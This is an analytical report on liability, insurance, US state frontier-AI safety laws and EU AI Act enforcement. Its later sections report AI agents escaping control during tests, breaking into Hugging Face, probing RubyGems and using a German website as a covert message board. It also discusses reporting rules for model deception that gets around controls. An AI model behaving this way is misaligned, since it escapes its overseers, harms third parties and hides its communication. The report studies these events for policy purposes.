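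Insurers have begun to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. In January 2026, the organisation that writes standard wording for most US commercial insurers introduced clauses excluding harm from generative AI. The broadest excludes injury, property damage and advertising claims such as defamation, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have also asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so.

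Insurers have only partly retreated from covering AI so far. The new standard clauses are optional, and many existing policies still cover losses involving AI, according to Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026). Trout thinks developers' existing policies probably cover most of the small accidents seen so far. But the same policies almost certainly exclude catastrophes such as war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

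A few insurers now sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that the biggest developers would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that nobody offers it. As an insurer he has an interest in saying so, but Anthropic told its investors much the same.

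Large developers can also insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A captive sets money aside for claims, but no outsider decides whether the parent is too dangerous to cover, and the parent's owners still bear the loss.

Small policies have some value because insurers often test a model before they cover it, which Hindustan Times describes as a de facto audit. But the size of the policy limits how much an insurer will spend on preventing a catastrophe. In the earlier example, a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. An insurer that has sold a $50 million policy can lose at most $50 million, so its expected loss from the catastrophe is $500. It would not pay for even one day of an engineer's time to investigate. If it did demand an expensive precaution, the developer could cancel the policy, because the cover is voluntary.

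### Why developers take too little care

Trout first asks whether developers already take about as much care as they should, in which case insurers could do little to make them more careful. He sees little room for improvement on small accidents that affect customers, because customers already reward developers for preventing them. He finds that developers fall much further short in preventing catastrophes that would harm outsiders.

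#### The race for customers

Trout argues that the race draws research money away from preventing rare disasters. As evidence, he cites reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities and OpenAI's decision to disband the team working on control of superhuman AI. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. This evidence is suggestive, but none of it measures how much safety research would be enough.

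An insurer that could only charge a fair premium would not reduce the pressure to race. The premium would replace an uncertain loss with a regular payment of the same average size, and a developer would still gain as much as before by being first. Trout expects insurers to help only because they can also require precautions of every client and do safety research themselves, and because they do not care which client wins the race. He therefore expects them to set a minimum level of safety rather than bring developers to the ideal level.

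#### Start-up survival

Small companies may worry more about running out of money than about causing an accident. Trout draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which a company can fail through poor profits or liability. If liability is the greater threat, the company may take more care than is efficient, because its owners want to keep its future profits. If poor profits are the greater threat, it takes even less care than its limited ability to pay would cause on its own.

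Suppose a start-up has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a ruinous accident this year. Three more months of testing would halve that chance, but the delay would raise the chance that investors abandon the company from 20% to 21%. Managers who want the company to survive would skip the testing, because it would reduce the risk of a ruinous accident by only 0.05 percentage points while raising the risk of commercial failure by one point.

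When Trout made this argument, investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion. Anthropic has since gone public at a valuation of more than $1 trillion and no longer depends on repeated funding rounds to keep operating, so the argument now applies better to younger developers.

#### Ability to pay

Trout was surprised to find that the judgment-proof problem was not the main distortion. He asked whether developers could pay $20 billion in damages, which he considers about the most that insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, but several start-ups could not. A catastrophe could cost far more, however. If it did $5 trillion of harm, $20 billion of insurance would cover 0.4% of it. Trout's result is therefore better evidence of what insurance can fix than of how well developers could compensate their victims.

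#### Shared research and overconfidence

A single insurer covering all the developers could pay for research that none of them would fund alone. It would have reason to fund the $100 million safety technique in the earlier example, because it would keep the whole $200 million saved in damages.

Trout also thinks insurers would be less overconfident than founders. Insurers have learned to charge more when they are unsure, because those that charged too little lost money.

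### Whether insurers could correct it

The second question is whether insurers would make the effort, and whether it would work. Frontier AI already meets some of Trout's conditions, but meeting the others would require a change in the law.

| Condition | Insurers do best with | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | A few large companies that can supply good data | Favourable |
| Size of policies | Limits so large that the insurer cannot wait for claims to learn about the risk | Unfavourable without a mandate |
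| Type of risk | Accidents that come to light quickly, in a technology that changes slowly | Mostly unfavourable |
| Liability | Clear, strict rules | Unfavourable under negligence, with little case law |
| Insurer | A specialist, ideally owned by its clients | None exists for AI catastrophes |
| Insurance market | One or a few insurers | Depends on the mandate |

### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear power meets nearly all of these conditions. When the industry began, power companies would not build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers would not provide it. So in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required reactor owners to carry insurance and limited what they could owe after an accident. Insurers responded by forming a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, to share the risk.

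The money for victims comes in layers:

| Layer | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | Insurance bought in advance from the pool | $500 million per site |
| Second | Payments by all reactor owners after an accident | $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge | A further payment by all owners if needed | Up to $7.9 million per reactor, or about $750 million |
| Anything more | Congress decides | No set amount |

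The first figure comes from *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the next two from *Nuclear Insurance*, both published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. In January 2024, the first layer rose from $450 million. Victims of one accident could receive a little over $16 billion in total. Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so the second layer would take more than six years to collect, based on figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). No accident has yet required more than the first layer.

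The second layer does little to reward care. After a disaster, the owner of the failed reactor would contribute the same amount per reactor as the most careful owner in the country. The cap weakens the incentive further, because if an accident caused $100 billion in harm, the whole industry would owe about 16% of it.

This layer also resembles Friedman's proposal to make AI developers cover one another's unpaid damages, although he would make the responsible company pay first. Congress added the layer in 1975, which should have given reactor owners a reason to monitor each other. According to Trout, they created no effective monitoring system until after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The possibility of having to pay was apparently too remote to change their behaviour.

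#### Did the insurers make reactors safer?

American Nuclear Insurers does much of what a private regulator should. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it considers riskier. Its ratings broadly agree with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reports. Insurers seem to have judged the overall danger well too. A 1981 study calculated from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once every 400 years of operation. The latest official estimate at the time was once in 20,000 years, and a 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. Some of this accuracy may have been luck, since premiums also include profit and a margin for uncertainty.

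But accurate pricing does not prove that insurers prevented accidents, and the pool had covered the industry for two decades when the Three Mile Island accident happened. The clearest improvement came afterwards, when reactor owners realised that one company's accident could turn the public against all of them. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and share good practice. They also formed a mutual, an insurer owned by its clients, to cover damage to their own plants. The mutual insures only members of the institute and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums.

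The institute relied mainly on peer pressure, but it could also turn to the regulator, the NRC, which can revoke a licence. In one case the institute forced out a plant owner's top executives by leaking damaging information to the NRC. Because every American reactor has had both insurers and a regulator, nobody can cleanly separate their effects. The history supports adding insurance to public regulation more than it supports replacing regulation with insurance.

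Nuclear power also differs from AI in that power companies were not competing to build the most powerful reactor first, so an owner that shut a plant for repairs did not risk losing its whole market to a rival.

### Designing a mandate

Trout warns against a broad mandate that required many companies to carry perhaps $100 million of cover. Insurers would spread their attention over thousands of small risks and exclude the catastrophic ones, while the largest developers used captives. He proposes a narrow one instead:

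- Only the few developers at the frontier would need the insurance.
- It would cover specified catastrophes, including attacks with biological or chemical weapons and the failure of critical infrastructure.
- Each policy would pay at least about $2 billion.
- Captives would not count, and insurers would need a strong credit rating.

Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of such cover, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects the market to fail above about $500 million. Under his proposal, government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurers create a joint pool if the developers did not. Trout prefers the mutual because it could borrow engineers from its members and would return any surplus to them.

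Even a very high premium would be small compared with the value of releasing models sooner. At a 10% rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, slightly more than Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If the insurer offered to halve the premium in return for delaying a model by a month, Anthropic would save $100 million. But if the delay reduced that month's sales by 2%, it would lose about $113 million in revenue.

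The insurer's main power would be to refuse cover. If developers could not legally operate without insurance, a refusal would have the same effect as denying a licence. However, Trout does not want a shortage of insurance to halt AI development, and an insurer created to guarantee cover would find it hard to turn a developer away. A mutual's members would also be competitors. They might all prefer lenient rules, or the laggards might try to use the rules to hold back the leader. An independent regulator could restrain both tendencies, but Trout acknowledges that private regulation might stop governments from developing the necessary expertise.

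A mandate would at least bind a developer's rivals too, except foreign ones that did not need access to the same market.

Compulsory insurance would still leave most of the potential harm from the largest disasters out of the premium. In the example of the $5 trillion catastrophe, an insurer with a $2 billion limit has an expected loss of only $20,000. Trout and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* both answer that preventing smaller disasters should also make larger ones less likely. For risks that no private insurer can cover, Trout suggests that government charge developers a premium based on the danger and spend the money on safety.

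Such a charge, if large enough, could slow a race like the one Gan models. For a 1 in 100,000 chance of $5 trillion of harm, the charge would be $50 million, which a leading developer would barely notice. For a 1 in 100 chance, it would be $50 billion, enough to make almost any developer reconsider a release. Governments have struggled to set such premiums even for familiar dangers. The federal flood insurance programme has had persistent trouble setting its prices, and under the Price-Anderson Act every reactor owner pays essentially the same rate.

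## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Safety regulation can require developers to take precautions before an accident or lawsuit, and without pressure from an insurer. In the United States, state legislatures have written most of the rules aimed specifically at frontier developers, because Congress has not. California's legislature passed a demanding bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted milder laws, which mainly require developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them.

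### A strict bill and a veto

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. Their developers would have had to hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They would also have needed a way to turn off the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

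The bill would also have let California's attorney general sue for damages and a penalty if a developer's violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. Reasonable care is also the test in an ordinary negligence suit, but the bill would have let the state act on a threat before anyone suffered harm.

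Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), also opposed it and said the bill would have stifled innovation and put California's place as the global hub of AI at "tremendous risk". According to Bustamante, writing for the European Audiovisual Observatory, Wiener dropped a proposed state division for frontier models after hearing from the industry. The amended bill passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9.

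Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Most of the reasons he gave in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) were unrelated to competition. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting. He also wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of how AI was developing.

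The competitiveness argument takes up much less of the message. Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned that the bill might curtail innovation. He did not mention China or predict that companies would leave the state. He also rejected the view that California had no role in regulating AI's national security risks and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted".

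Newsom's objection about size is an argument for covering more models. His objection about high-risk settings doesn't account for general-purpose chatbots, which can help someone make a weapon at home. A year later, he signed a law that also uses a computing threshold and applies regardless of where a model is used. The new law placed a much lighter burden on developers, which suggests that the burden mattered more to him than he implied in his veto message. But a working group of experts had advised him in the meantime, so the lack of evidence may have been a real concern too.

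### Disclosure instead

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and protects employees who report serious dangers. Developers and members of the public can report safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the California Governor's Office (2025). Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that the law omits the "kill switch" and outside audits proposed earlier.

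New York's bill also became milder before it took effect. The legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned the release of any model creating an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That version set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she thought it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments removed the ban, cut the fines by 90% and brought the act into line with California's law.

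Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which adds a yearly audit. Under all three laws, a frontier model is one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a company that trains such models and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

The laws cover only catastrophic risks. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines these as foreseeable risks that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have helped someone create or release a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The laws would therefore not apply to Weil's phishing agent unless it stole a very large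 amount of money.

In September 2026, California added two laws about the people who check AI systems. SB 813 creates a category of state-designated assessors called independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors.

| Law | Main requirements | Maximum penalty | Enforcer | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Large developers publish and follow a safety framework; developers report serious incidents within 15 days; whistleblower protection | $1 million per violation | Attorney general | January 2026 |
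| RAISE Act (New York) | Same framework duties; incident reports within 72 hours; large developers file a disclosure statement and pay a fee | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Attorney general; an office in the Department of Financial Services handles reports and filings | January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | As in New York, plus yearly independent audits and whistleblower protection | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Attorney general; the state's emergency management agency handles reports and filings | Filings January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 |
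| SB 813 (California) | State designates expert assessors; developers may use them voluntarily | None for developers that do not take part | Government Operations Agency | Agency must act by January 2028 |
| AB 1405 (California) | Auditors register and meet independence rules | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general | Government Operations Agency | January 2029 |

### Enforceable promises

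A safety framework under these laws must cover, among other things, how the developer decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does about that danger, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The developer decides for itself how much danger is too much and which precautions to take, because the laws specify neither. The state can then hold the developer to what it wrote.

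Suppose a company promises not to release any model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon until outside experts have tested its safeguards. If the company breaks that promise, the attorney general can seek a fine, even if nobody is hurt. A rival that promises only to run its own tests can release an equally dangerous model without outside testing and break no rule.

The laws also prohibit developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. This weakens the incentive to publish an impressive framework and ignore it.

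Large developers must send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including models not yet released to the public, normally every three months. The summaries could help regulators notice the kind of secret racing that undermines pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but they are confidential, so competitors would still not see them.

### What stops a developer from promising less

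A developer can weaken its framework at any time without approval, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The fines even give developers a reason to promise less, because they can be fined for breaking a commitment but not for declining to make one.

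Several things limit how much developers can cut from their frameworks. A framework that left out a required topic would not comply with the law. The published justification also lets employees, customers and journalists see what a company has dropped. Illinois requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers and to tell those staff each month what the company is doing about their reports.

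Lawsuits could matter more than any of these laws. New York's law and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both leave duties under other laws intact. A victim trying to show that a developer should have taken a precaution could point to one that the developer deleted from its previous year's framework.

Developers must also explain how they incorporate the industry's accepted best practices. This requirement helps if most companies are careful and one is not, but if they all relax their frameworks together, the best practices weaken too. A judge in a negligence case can find a whole industry careless, as in the tugboat case, but the state laws don't let any official reject a framework as too weak. New York's new office can write rules, but its stated powers cover reporting and publication, not minimum precautions.

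In the earlier race between teams with capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, a common minimum safety level of 0.6 let the stronger team win at 0.8. Under a disclosure law, the stronger team might promise 0.6 by itself, and the weaker team could then win by promising 0.3. The stronger team would have to lower its promise, and each could lawfully keep undercutting the other until the stronger team reached 0.2, the same level as without the law.

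Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think a credible commitment to caution can slow a race. A developer's framework would be a more credible commitment if a weaker version took effect only after, say, six months' notice. Neither New York nor Illinois requires any notice.

### Evidence from the first year

There is little public evidence on whether these laws have changed what developers do. Only California's applied during 2026, and it mostly required things the leading companies were already doing. New York's legislature found that major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, though their disclosures were inconsistent. The number of frameworks is therefore weak evidence of a law's effect. Better evidence would be a developer keeping a burdensome commitment it would otherwise have dropped.

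An early dispute shows how hard it is to establish that a company broke its own safety framework. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying the framework required them only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. Such an allegation leads to a fine only if the attorney general takes it to court, and a company that writes its own rules can word them vaguely enough to dispute whether it broke them.

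Incident reports provide little public evidence because the states keep them confidential. California is due to publish anonymised summaries from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029.

The laws also define a reportable incident narrowly. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if somebody dies or is injured. Other harm counts if a catastrophic risk has materialised, meaning many casualties or more than $1 billion of damage. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can count without any injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

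The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 happened during a test and injured nobody, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it. That depends on whether its agents deceived the company and what the test was designed to provoke. If a reporting rule might not cover one of the most serious AI incidents of the year, regulators cannot count on it for much warning of a worse one.

### Fines and the value of an early release

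Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged about $184 million a day. The table lists the maximum fines and how long Anthropic would take to earn each one at that rate.

| Law | First violation | Later violation |
|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois, as enacted | $1 million (8 minutes) | $3 million (23 minutes) |
| RAISE Act before the amendments | $10 million (1.3 hours) | $30 million (3.9 hours) |
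| SB 1047, for a model that cost $1 billion to train | $100 million (13 hours) | $300 million (39 hours) |

BillTrack50 (2025) gives the maximum under SB 53 as $1 million, the same as for a first violation in the other two states.

Suppose Anthropic could release a model a month early by skipping a test that its framework required, and the early release raised that month's sales by 2%. Anthropic would gain about $113 million in revenue. Even if only half of that were profit, the profit would be 56 times the maximum fine for a first violation. The penalty in SB 1047 could have cancelled the gain, but it would have applied only when a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat.

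The fines could add up if a court counted each day or each model as a separate violation, which the New York act neither provides for nor rules out. Besides the fine, a public lawsuit could frighten customers, lower the share price and give injured people evidence for their own suits. These effects might matter to a company that depends on its reputation for safety, but they would matter less to a developer whose customers mainly want a better and cheaper model.

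New York and Illinois will also require large developers to file a disclosure statement before they operate in the state. This is closer to registration than to a licence, because the developer only has to identify itself, provide contact details and pay its share of the administrative costs. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus the unpaid costs.

The low stakes may help explain why the industry became friendlier to regulation. OpenAI fought SB 1047, but it and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald. The House passed that bill unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. OpenAI's support is only weak evidence for Bueno de Mesquita's suggestion that companies may sincerely want common rules, because the Illinois law lets each company choose its own precautions.

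### Objections and replies

#### Fifty different rules

In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe the Illinois act as part of an emerging patchwork of state laws. If every state wrote its own rules, reconciling them would use up money that developers could have spent on safety. Some companies and politicians therefore want Congress to override state AI laws altogether.

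The three states' laws are fairly uniform so far. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that all three use the same core template, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says that California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports. A developer can write one framework for all three states and report incidents in each of them within New York's 72-hour deadline. Illinois also bars its cities from adding their own rules for frontier models. According to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026), one witness told Illinois legislators that aligned state laws could create "a de facto national direction of travel".

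New York and Illinois have also prepared for a federal law. New York may let developers satisfy its incident-reporting rule by following an equivalent federal one. Illinois would accept compliance with federal rules in place of its whole act if those rules also required comparable audits. The reply depends on other states continuing to copy the template, which they don't have to do.

The RAISE Act applies to any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York, so a developer cannot escape it by moving its offices to Texas unless it also gives up its New York customers. The act also binds out-of-state and foreign rivals that do business in New York. Both features lessen the related worry that strict states will drive developers away.

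#### Costs for small firms

Writing reports and paying auditors is easier for a company the size of Google than for a start-up. If compliance cost $5 million a year, a developer with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 1% of its revenue on compliance, while Anthropic would spend less than 0.01%.

Most of this objection does not apply because of the laws' thresholds. A company that adapts someone else's model with modest computing power has no duties under these laws. A company that trains a frontier model but earns less than $500 million has only a few, such as publishing basic facts about each new model and reporting serious incidents. New York also exempts academic research at its universities.

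Under the exemption, a start-up with $400 million in revenue could train one of the world's most capable models without publishing a safety framework. It would also face no fine under the main penalty sections in New York and Illinois for failing to report an incident, because those sections cover only large developers. The laws are most lenient towards start-ups, including those at risk of failing financially, which Trout expects to take especially little care.

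#### Audits that certify paperwork

From 2028, Illinois will require every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from trusting companies' own accounts to verifying them. But the auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, including following its own framework, so a developer that promised very little in its framework and did it would pass.

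Auditors must have experience working with experts in frontier AI safety, and they must assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The developer must give them the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, and publish a redacted version of their report. The audit does not strengthen the developer's promises, but it should make them much harder to break secretly.

Auditors also have a reason to be lenient, because the developer chooses and pays them. Illinois bans payment that depends on the result and bars either side from having a financial interest in the other, but a developer unhappy with an audit can still hire another auditor the following year. California's AB 1405 will bar registered auditors from seeking a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would have made them wait until 12 months after the audit, according to CalMatters'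 *AB 1405* (2026).

SB 813 comes closer to answering the objection. In *SB 813*, its analysis of an earlier version of the bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes verification organisations as "super-auditors" that could judge whether a model exceeds the legal minimum. They could in principle examine how dangerous the model is, not only whether the developer followed its own procedures.

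However, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the scheme as voluntary. Under an earlier draft, if a certified model injured someone, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The legislature removed this provision, which keeps negligence suits as strong as they were and avoids the kind of conditional protection that van der Merwe and colleagues warn about, but also removes the main legal benefit of certification. Customers or insurers may still ask for an assessment, but a developer that expects a bad result can decline to have one.

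## The European Union's AI Act and product liability rules

The AI Act, which the European Union (EU) adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to reduce the risks from them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can order a developer to do more. This comes close to the power to reject a developer's safety framework for being too weak, which no official in California, New York or Illinois has. The Act covers any company that offers such a model in the EU, so American and Chinese developers have the same duties as European ones.

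### Duties for the most capable models

Under the Act, a model's provider is the company that puts it on the market. All providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks, must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The Commission can add other models that are about as capable to this category. These duties do not depend on a provider's revenue, so a start-up that trains a frontier model has the same duties as Google.

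Under *Article 55* of the Act, providers of models with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that stem from the model's development
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack

The risks the Act covers include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Most victims would be third parties, so customers have little reason to pay for protection against these risks. The Act does not cover AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

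### The code of practice

Article 55 does not specify how much risk is too much. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, fills in many of the details. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

A company that signs the safety chapter writes a framework stating in advance how much risk it will accept. It then tests each new model and compares the estimated risk with that limit. If the risk is too high, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. It also normally brings in outside evaluators, and it sends a report on its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

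Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI, which the article calls X, signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign.

Meta still has the same legal duties. A provider that has not signed the code must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Signing makes compliance easier to show, and the Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

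Developers choose their own risk limits under the Act, much as they do under the state laws, but the Commission can find their precautions inadequate. A disclosure law lets rivals undercut each other's safety promises, and the Commission could prevent this by rejecting weak precautions. The Act sets no minimum level of safety, so the minimum in practice depends on what the Commission demands. The requirement for state-of-the-art testing may also raise that minimum over time, because when one company develops a better test, its competitors can be required to use it too.

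### Fines

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, fine providers and order them to reduce risks. It can fine a provider if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the rules, gave misleading answers, ignored an order or refused access for an evaluation, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

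The European Commission's official text of *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of worldwide turnover "in the preceding financial year" or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law firm Freshfields reads "turnover" as that of the whole corporate group, so a fine on Google could reflect its advertising revenue too.

The maximum fine for a fast-growing company depends heavily on which year's revenue is used. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was about $4.6 billion, and 3% of that is about $138 million, or 18 hours of revenue at its third-quarter pace in 2026. Article 101 does not specify which event the financial year must precede. In EU competition law, the equivalent phrase means the year before the Commission's decision. On that reading, the $138 million maximum applies only to a decision made in 2026, and a fine imposed in 2027 would depend on 2026 revenue. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue and growth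 rates imply sales of about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If the fourth quarter matched the third, the year's total would be about $50 billion and the maximum fine about $1.5 billion.

That is large enough to change some decisions. In the earlier example, Anthropic gained about $57 million in profit by skipping a test to release a model a month early. If the company thought it had a 4% chance of being fined $1.5 billion, the expected fine would exceed that profit. But if an early release were worth $4 billion in profit, even a certain fine would not deter it. The cap depends on the company's size, regardless of how much harm it risks or how much it gains by being first.

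### Losing the market

The Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model. If Anthropic kept earning revenue at its third-quarter pace and a fifth of it came from the EU, a six-month EU ban on all its models would cost it about $6.8 billion in sales, more than four times the maximum fine.

While a developer's product was banned, its customers would move to competitors, and some would stay there. A ban is therefore a better deterrent for developers in a race than a fine, which leaves their competitive position almost intact.

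A ban has weaknesses too. The developer could keep training the model and sell it elsewhere. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that a provider can announce that it has fixed the problem or switched to another model (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). European businesses would also lose a product their foreign competitors could still use, which makes the threat of a ban less credible. The EU has already had trouble getting access to new models. It sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed in June 2026 to share it, The Next Web reports.

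### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office used its new powers quickly, sending two sets of formal requests for information in late August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, it asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. It therefore asked most of the companies about copyright and transparency, not catastrophic risk.

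In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins by their agents during tests. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered these insufficient. The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026), by the technology site KultureGeek. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson for the Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers.

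By then the Commission had not fined any developer under these rules or taken a model off the market. At least five months will have passed between the attack on Hugging Face and the start of any formal case. Customers move to new models so quickly that an order to withdraw the models involved in a summer incident might have little effect on a developer by the time it arrived. An order requiring stricter testing of the developer's next models would matter more.

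#### Incident reports

The reporting duty may already have had some effect. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* cites officials as saying that both companies told the Commission about their break-ins before the public learned of them. OpenAI also filed an incident report on the Hugging Face attack, which it may not have had to report under California's law.

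OpenAI did not report every incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found that the company had filed no report about one in May, when its agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software. Independent researchers said the agents had looked for a way to exploit a security flaw, but OpenAI said it could not confirm this. The company also had not reported that its agents had used a German website as a message board. Researchers counted 3,103 agents and 14,666 edits there over about seven weeks, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026).

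OpenAI may have had no duty to report either incident. The Act defines a serious incident mainly by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. Thousands of agents leaving messages for each other do not clearly qualify. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Companies decide first whether an incident is serious enough to report, so the Commission, like the American states, may miss early signs of danger.

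#### Models that are still in testing

The attacks also exposed a dispute about when the Act starts to apply. The Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes. Yet Article 55 requires providers to reduce risks that stem from development. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired.

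Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that an EU official said the Commission would not apply the AI Act's rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, say current rules do not cover research, testing or development.

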